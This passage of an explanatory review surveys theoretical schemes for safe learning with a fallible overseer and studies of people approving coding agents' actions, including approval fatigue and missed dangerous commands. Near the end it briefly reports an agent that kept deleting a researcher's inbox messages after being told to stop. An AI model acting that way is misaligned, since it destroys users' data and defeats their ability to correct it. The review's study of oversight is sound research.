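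- the overseer never takes an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and so never enters a trap; and
- the overseer takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

The second condition is easy to meet. In a task with ten actions and no traps, an overseer who chooses at random meets it for ε = 0.05. The first condition allows no exceptions, so an overseer who enters a trap once in a billion steps fails it.

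*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) introduced this condition. An earlier version of the scheme, in which only the overseer could see the reward, required the optimal action to be the overseer's most likely choice.

The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Each combines a model of the environment with a model of the overseer. The algorithm then works as follows:

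1. At regular intervals, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to their current probabilities, and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, the agent checks all the remaining hypotheses. If every one of them gives the overseer some chance of taking that action in that state, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates.
3. The agent updates the probabilities from what it has seen and deletes any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

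The check in step 2 keeps the agent out of traps as long as the true hypothesis remains. Under that hypothesis, the overseer has no chance of entering a trap, so any action that leads into one fails the check.

The agent may delete the true hypothesis by bad luck, but the probability of this is at most η(N − 1). A lower η makes it less likely but requires more delegations. Each delegation provides information of the order of ηε about which hypothesis is true, and the initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is of the order of

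ln N / (ηε)

With ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the risk of deleting the true hypothesis is at most 9%, and the formula gives about 2,300 delegations. Lowering η to 0.001 reduces the bound on the risk to 0.9% but raises the number of delegations to about 23,000.

Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, so the agent can do much better than its overseer. Total regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4), where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter under the discount γ. Ignoring other factors, a horizon of 100 million steps gives a bound of one million on regret, or 1% of the largest possible loss, and a bound of 100 on delegations.

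With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the omitted factors raise the regret bound at that horizon from 1% to more than 70% of the largest possible loss, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1 and recoverable mistakes cause no loss. Below about 28 million steps, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle but does not show that it is practical.

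The 2017 version also allows for "corrupt" states, in which neither the reward nor the overseer is reliable, for example because the agent has tampered with them. The overseer must never lead the agent from an uncorrupted state into a corrupt one. The proof treats every corrupt state as a trap with no reward, so the agent learns to avoid them.

### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that protects itself by assuming the worst. The main performance results do not require a safe overseer. They require only that the agent considers the overseer's policy and the true environment possible. The sets of policies and environments it considers can both be countably infinite.

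At each step, the agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most likely ones until their total exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value among those models. Suppose three models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two:

| | Value under the first model | Value under the second model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
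| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Policy B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent chooses B. With β = 0.85 it would keep only the first model and choose A, and with β = 0.99 it would also consider the third.

A pessimist seldom tries anything new, so the agent needs the overseer to show it what is possible. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one model of the overseer at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the overseer would earn in that world. It asks if

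overseer's value > pessimistic value + random positive amount

or if the pessimistic value is 0. If the overseer's value is 0.8, the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent asks with a probability of 15%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the expected future reward of the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as high as the overseer's, while the probability of asking the overseer falls to 0. Both results hold in the limit, with no bound on how long convergence takes. The agent can also outperform the overseer. In one example, the overseer tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

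Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For an event E, it considers a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so any policy that causes E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then prefers another policy or, if every policy has a worst-case value of 0, asks the overseer. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

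1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gave this model. If w is 0.001, a guarantee of 99% requires β = 0.99999.

Nobody has to describe E in advance, which is an advantage over blocking schemes. Cohen and Hutter warn that an overseer watching for danger may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to it, even if the overseer would never carry out that sequence by accident. However, the theorem does not cover actions that the overseer takes. It also requires reasoning over a vast set of models, which cannot be computed in practice unless the set is very simple.

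### Asking in unfamiliar states

Both earlier schemes use explicit models of the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace these models with a measure of similarity between states. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in a step after taking action a in state s is μ(s, a). The chance of surviving a whole run is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. A run of 1,000 steps with a survival probability of 0.9999 at each step ends in catastrophe about 9.5% of the time.

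Their overseer, the mentor, follows a fixed policy m that always gives the same answer in the same state. The policy need not be optimal, but it has to satisfy a condition they call local generalization:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′)

The overseer's action in s′ is almost as safe in a similar state s as the overseer's action in s. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, using it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk. For example, an X-ray showing a 3 mm spot should usually call for the same response as one showing a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the distance measure has to treat the two spots as far apart. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to tell how far a state is from the ones it has asked about.

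This condition is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose share of queries falls towards zero can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the overseer is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the states into many small sections, each with its own right action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks in only 1,000 of the sections. With no information about the rest, it picks the wrong action in about half of them. If each wrong action adds an average risk of one in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

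The positive results therefore also assume a limit on how complicated the overseer's policy can be. The policy must come from a class that the agent knows and that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless.

The 2025 paper extends the approach to tasks in which actions have lasting effects and the agent also has to earn reward. Its proof consists of three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

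1. **From constant feedback to occasional queries.** An ordinary learner finds out the overseer's action after every step. The new agent asks at random on k of T steps, on average, and learns only from those. It makes up to T/k times as many mistakes as the ordinary learner would make in k steps.
2. **From few mistakes to few catastrophes.** Before taking an action, the agent looks for an earlier state within a distance r where the overseer took the same action. If it finds none, it asks and does what the overseer does. Because of local generalization, a mistake that passes this check adds at most L · r to the risk.
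3. **From few catastrophes to high reward.** The agent needs no further change. If its total added risk is ρ, its expected reward over the run is at most (T + 1) · ρ below the overseer's, provided that rewards also satisfy local generalization.

With a million steps, states that vary in one dimension and L = 1, the paper's settings give about 32,000 random queries and r = 0.001. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 mistakes. Together they raise the risk by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the agent loses at most about 3.2% of the reward.

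For states with n dimensions, both the number of queries and the regret grow at most as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. The share of steps with a query therefore tends to zero, but very slowly when n is large:

| Dimensions of the state | Share of steps with a query, for a million steps | Steps needed to reduce this share to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 3 | 18% | 10^16 |
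| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so a robot would need a far more compact description of its situation. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They also note that the agent must measure distances perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, an unsolved problem. Some initial data from the overseer could greatly reduce the number of queries.

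### How a small error rate adds up

Now suppose that the overseer makes a fatal mistake with a probability of 0.1% each time the agent asks, independently of earlier queries. After n queries, the probability of disaster is

1 − 0.999^n

For 1,000 queries, this is about 63%. To keep the total risk at about 1%, the agent could ask only ten times.

| Fatal errors per query | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 32,000 queries |
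|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 27% |

The last column is roughly the number of random queries in the one-dimensional example. A falling query rate does not prevent this, because the total risk depends on the number of queries rather than their share of all steps.

Asking the overseer less often reduces the risk compared with leaving the overseer in control throughout. An overseer who acts at every one of a million steps has a thousand times as many chances to make a mistake as one who answers 1,000 queries. But this helps only if the agent's own actions are safer than the overseer's. The overseer's mistakes can also corrupt what the agent learns.

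### One slip can make a danger look safe

The overseer may slip and get away with it. Suppose a delivery robot can take a road or a shortcut along a ledge, and it falls off the ledge in 10% of crossings. In Kosoy's algorithm, it might start with two equally likely hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | The shortcut | The overseer's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| True | Fatal in 10% of crossings | Always takes the road |
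| False | Safe and faster than the road | Takes the road 80% of the time and the shortcut 20% |

When the robot draws the false hypothesis, it would choose the shortcut. The true hypothesis assigns zero probability to the overseer taking the shortcut, so the robot delegates. Each time the overseer takes the road, the odds of the false hypothesis fall by a fifth. After 21 delegations, its probability is below 1%, so with η = 0.01 the robot deletes it and keeps to the road.

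But suppose that on one of these occasions the overseer takes the shortcut by mistake and crosses safely. This was impossible under the true hypothesis, so the robot's probability for the true hypothesis drops to 0 and it becomes certain of the false one. The shortcut now passes the safety check every time. If the robot takes it ten times, it has a 65% chance of falling. If the overseer slips 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one slip in 21 delegations is about 2%.

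The same thing happens with any number of hypotheses. After the agent sees the overseer take an action in some state, it keeps only the hypotheses under which the overseer could have taken it. From then on, the action counts as safe in that state under every remaining hypothesis. If the overseer could not have taken the action under any hypothesis, none remain, and Kosoy allows the agent to behave arbitrarily.

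Including a small chance of a slip in every hypothesis would not repair the algorithm. An action passes the check if the overseer has any chance of taking it, so every action would then pass. A repair would have to distinguish rare actions from deliberate ones, and the proof would no longer apply.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a similar weakness. If the overseer causes E and rewards continue, the agent can reject the model that predicted zero reward after E. The theorem then no longer applies to the agent causing E, because E is no longer unprecedented. "E happens twice" could count as a new event, but the guarantee for it is weaker if the agent initially gives more complicated models lower probabilities.

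The algorithms by Plaut and colleagues assume that the overseer always gives the same answer in the same state, and a random slip breaks this assumption. If the overseer slips in an unfamiliar state, the agent stores the wrong action as familiar for every state within distance r. This removes a safeguard, but the agent takes the wrong action only if its learning algorithm also proposes it. One wrong answer only lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with it, so this part of the algorithm tolerates a slip better than a method that deletes the true hypothesis after one wrong answer.

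### Regret that leaves out the overseer's errors

The bounds by Plaut and colleagues, like those for imitation learning, limit only how much worse the agent does than the overseer. If the overseer always takes the shortcut, an agent that does the same therefore has no regret, even with the 10% risk at every crossing.

If the overseer is bad enough, even a reckless agent meets such a bound. An overseer with a 0.1% fatal risk per step has about a 0.0045% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The 2024 paper defines regret as the overseer's chance of survival minus the agent's, so no agent's regret can exceed about 0.0045%, even if it causes a catastrophe on its first step. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee becomes trivial when the overseer is sure to fail eventually, although it can still show how quickly the agent becomes unsafe. They argue that high-stakes uses need an overseer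 who is almost always safe, and that without one "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether".

Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee also does not account for the overseer's fatal errors, but for a different reason. It compares the future rewards of the agent's policy and the overseer's policy from the same history. If the overseer has already ruined the run, both policies have equally poor prospects, so the agent still counts as performing at the overseer's level.

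Kosoy's definition of regret would count such an error because it compares the agent with the optimal policy, but her theorem assumes that the error never happens.

### Can anyone be that safe?

Kosoy wrote in 2017 that her condition is "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". The condition also removes one of the main reasons to want such an agent, since an overseer who can already avoid every catastrophe doesn't need help avoiding them.

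She later weakened the condition in a variant called catastrophe mitigation. According to *New paper* (2019), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an agent in this variant can prevent catastrophes that its overseer could not prevent alone. The variant separates dangerous states, where a catastrophe looms, from safe ones, where the danger has passed. In a dangerous state, each step may lead to disaster with a small probability δ, because of either the overseer's choice or the environment. In safe states, the overseer must still never lower the best achievable long-run reward.

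In one example, the overseer can recognise a good plan but can find one only by trying steps at random. If the plan consists of n choices between two options, the search takes on the order of 2^n steps, or about a billion for n = 30. With a risk of 1/n^5 per step, disaster is almost certain before the overseer finds the plan. The agent learns from the overseer which plans are good and works out the steps itself. As n grows, the agent's probability of disaster tends to zero, but the proven bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so, ignoring constants, it is still 10% when n is 10,000.

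The weaker condition would not help the robot at the ledge if the robot starts in a safe state, because the overseer's slip would take it from safety into danger, which the condition still forbids.

A critic in an online discussion of the scheme asked why anyone should assume such an overseer exists. The overseer may need to understand the agent's plans and its model of the world to know which actions are catastrophic. Someone who acts sensibly alone may not do so after taking over an AI's plan halfway through. The critic gave the example of an agent building a nuclear reactor under an overseer who does not know how reactors work.

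Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem and suggested that the overseer keep a diary of their reasoning. The diary would be part of the environment, so the agent would learn to keep one too, and the overseer could read the agent's diary before taking over. An overseer would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the agent would not do so either. The critic replied that writing the plan down amounts to making the agent transparent. Kosoy answered that this transparency would follow from the way the agent learns, so designers would not need a separate method to build it in. She had no formal analysis of the idea, and it would not protect the agent from an overseer who reads a correct explanation and still presses the wrong button.

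## Human approval of software agents' actions

A language-model agent that writes code or manages email works through separate commands, and a program can hold each one until a person approves it. The overseer of a robot, by contrast, often has to judge an action while it is happening. Holding commands makes it easy to require human approval for every risky action, but the person still has to read and understand each request.

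### Prompts, interruptions and questions

| | Gate | Correction | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | A rule or classifier picks the actions that need approval | Approval or refusal, sometimes with a new instruction | Reading each request |
| Interruption | The user decides when to stop the agent | A new instruction | Watching the agent work |
| Question (a query) | The agent decides when to ask | An answer, or a choice between options | The interruption and the time to answer |

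A permission prompt resembles the blocking schemes for game-playing agents, but the person's reply affects only the rest of the session and does not normally retrain the model. Clicking "don't ask again" has a longer effect because it turns one approval into a standing rule, so a careless click repeats the same error whenever the rule applies.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic says these requests lead people to stop paying close attention. In August 2026, the company made its automatic check the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

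### How often people approve, reject and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people aren't reading the prompts.

Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that turns them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that allow some shell commands to run without approval. Most of these users have a rule covering an interpreter such as Python, which lets the agent run practically anything.

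Oversight also changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the agent's work between starting and stopping) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. However, users who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

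Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) independently collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. They objected far more often once the agent had stopped, and about 46% of their messages corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic found the opposite on complex tasks, where the agent asked for clarification more often than users interrupted. The two groups of users differ, so it is unclear which pattern is typical.

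Most human correction therefore comes after the agent has finished a stretch of work. This does little harm if the user can undo the work. Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models and judged only 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible.

### When approval becomes routine

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

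The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of them. A person who reviewed the commands the check let through the way the testers did would therefore add little protection.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify the new default. The automatic check's advantage may also be smaller when the danger is less obvious. In tests by Yang and colleagues, automatic checkers approved 54% to 93% of actions that exceeded what the user had allowed.

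People did better in a shorter test with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action refused those seven 60% of the time and approved the required ones 94% of the time. Some approvals may reflect preferences rather than mistakes, as 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

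Showing people fewer prompts did not make them stricter. In a second group, an automatic reviewer handled eight of the harmless actions, leaving ten prompts. These participants approved 46% of the unauthorised actions, compared with 40% in the first group. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. The third group's result is harder to compare, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to that group and its "never" rules had already blocked some actions. Eighteen prompts in under three minutes are too few to test fatigue.

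### Errors the reviewer cannot see

Attention does not help if the prompt leaves out what matters. Most approval prompts in commercial agents show a raw command on a single line, according to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. This kind of error is systematic, because a second reviewer would see the same harmless-looking line.

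Showing more of the agent's work may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge a web-browsing agent's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants saw the agent's steps and screenshots, either in the existing interface or in a new one that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

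Accuracy was 73% with the existing interface and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants were more confident in their mistaken approvals with the new interface (4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6). In an earlier study of other designs, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

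These participants had a browser, and many did the tasks themselves to check the answers. A reviewer who could not do the tasks could not check answers this way and would probably miss more errors, but the study did not test that.

The evidence from programming is indirect. Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people. Yet users objected to the agent's output about equally often in both kinds of session. The difference may partly reflect the projects, but it suggests that users can object often without catching security flaws. *CentaurEval* (2025) describes people who accepted an agent's misreading of the task, and others who let an agent pursue the wrong approach for more than 40 minutes before reviewing its output.

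### How prompt volume affects what gets through

Suppose an agent takes N actions, of which a share e is harmful. If a share f of the harmful actions triggers a prompt, and the reviewer catches a share d of those, then

harmful actions that get through = N · e · (1 − f · d)

More prompts can raise f but lower d. Take a session of 200 actions, four of which (2%) are harmful. Based on Anthropic's experiment, assume that the reviewer catches 17% of the harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that.

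| Which actions trigger a prompt | Prompts | Harmful actions the reviewer sees | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 4 | 0.32 | 3.68 |
| 40 at random | 40 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 3.86 |
| 40 chosen by a filter that finds 75% of the harmful ones | 40 | 3 | 0.51 | 3.49 |
| The same 40, if the reviewer catches 60% | 40 | 3 | 1.80 | 2.20 |

With the filter, the reviewer catches more harmful actions while answering a fifth as many prompts. The filter must flag at least 47% of the harmful actions for the reviewer to catch as many as when asked about every action. Yan's participants averaged eight seconds per decision, so 200 prompts would take 26 minutes and 40 would take about five.

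The larger gain comes from better detection by the reviewer. If the reviewer detects 17% of harmful actions, most get through regardless of which actions trigger a prompt. At 60%, the rate at which Yan's participants refused unauthorised actions, the filter's misses become important because they account for one of the 2.2 harmful actions that get through.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation assumes the decline, so it shows how fatigue could affect oversight but doesn't measure how quickly real reviewers tire.

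### Teaching agents when to ask

Permission prompts cover actions the agent has already chosen. An agent that lacks information it needs to choose well must notice the gap and ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, they removed three to five essential details, made them vague or contradicted them. The agent could question a simulated human, a program that returned the stored detail if the question targeted it and "irrelevant question" otherwise.

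Four leading models from early 2026 solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they received all the details at the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for missing ones. On the programming tasks, success fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The agent needs every missing detail to pass a task, so finding only some of them isn't enough. The best model on the database tasks found 61% of the missing details. If it found each one independently, it would find all of them in a task with four missing details only 14% of the time.

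Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning. A question earned 0.3 if it targeted a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one. Under these rewards alone, asking raises the expected reward if the chance of targeting a gap is above 25%. A final reward for the share of gaps found encourages further questions. The trained model asked better questions and solved more held-out tasks, and training on one kind of task also helped with the other. But the reward for a question does not depend on whether the answer is true, so this training cannot teach a model to allow for false answers.

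REVOIR, by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, needs no training. Like the off-switch game, it treats the person and the agent as partners, only one of whom knows the goal. The agent

1. lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation;
2. simulates the user's answer to a possible question under these guesses;
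3. estimates how much better its action would be after each answer; and
4. asks if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the question to the user.

In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a finished answer, REVOIR often answered before asking questions.

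The penalty for asking a question can also depend on the user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) uses simulated users with different preferences, such as answering questions only at the start or answering only multiple-choice questions, and penalises the agent for asking questions that a user doesn't want.

The simulated users in these tests are rarely wrong about what they want. REVOIR uses a language model that is given the true goal. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), only four of 312 replies were incorrect. *MultiVerse* (2026) cites an older benchmark whose simulated user made errors in 40% to 47% of conversations. It also cites a later version that reduced this to 16% in a new domain by restricting what the user could do. Removing such errors makes comparisons between agents fairer, but leaves untested how the agents would handle a mistaken user.

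*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes fallible partners. In each of 324 scenarios, a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it, given the cost of each option and the rules that govern the partner's reliability. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice all three times in 314 scenarios. The other six models did so in 56% to 82% of scenarios and often paid for needless checks. In one case, they paid 0.30 for a check that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Of 108 needless checks in one group of scenarios, 61 would not have improved later decisions even if they had been free.

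### What carries over from robots

An overseer's slow reactions matter less for a text agent, because it can usually wait or, as in the model by Wang and colleagues, do other parts of the task in the meantime. But a person who wants to interrupt an agent must still do so before it does damage. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A program that holds each action until a person approves it does not depend on the agent following such instructions.

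The pattern of missed errors in supervising robots does not carry over well to approving commands. People who supervised a mostly successful robot arm missed fewer than 3% of its failures and were more likely to interrupt a good attempt than to miss a failure. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that it is easy to see a robot arm moving a shape towards the wrong hole, whereas the text of a command may not show its effect. The arm also failed in a quarter of its trials, while each tester saw only one planted command.

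Stalled progress prompts people to intervene in both settings, but it accounts for a smaller share of interventions with coding agents. Anthropic found that 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

As with robots, the person not objecting is weak evidence that an action was good. A failed software test can expose a mistake that the person approved, as the task reward can for a robot, but tests may not catch a leaked password.
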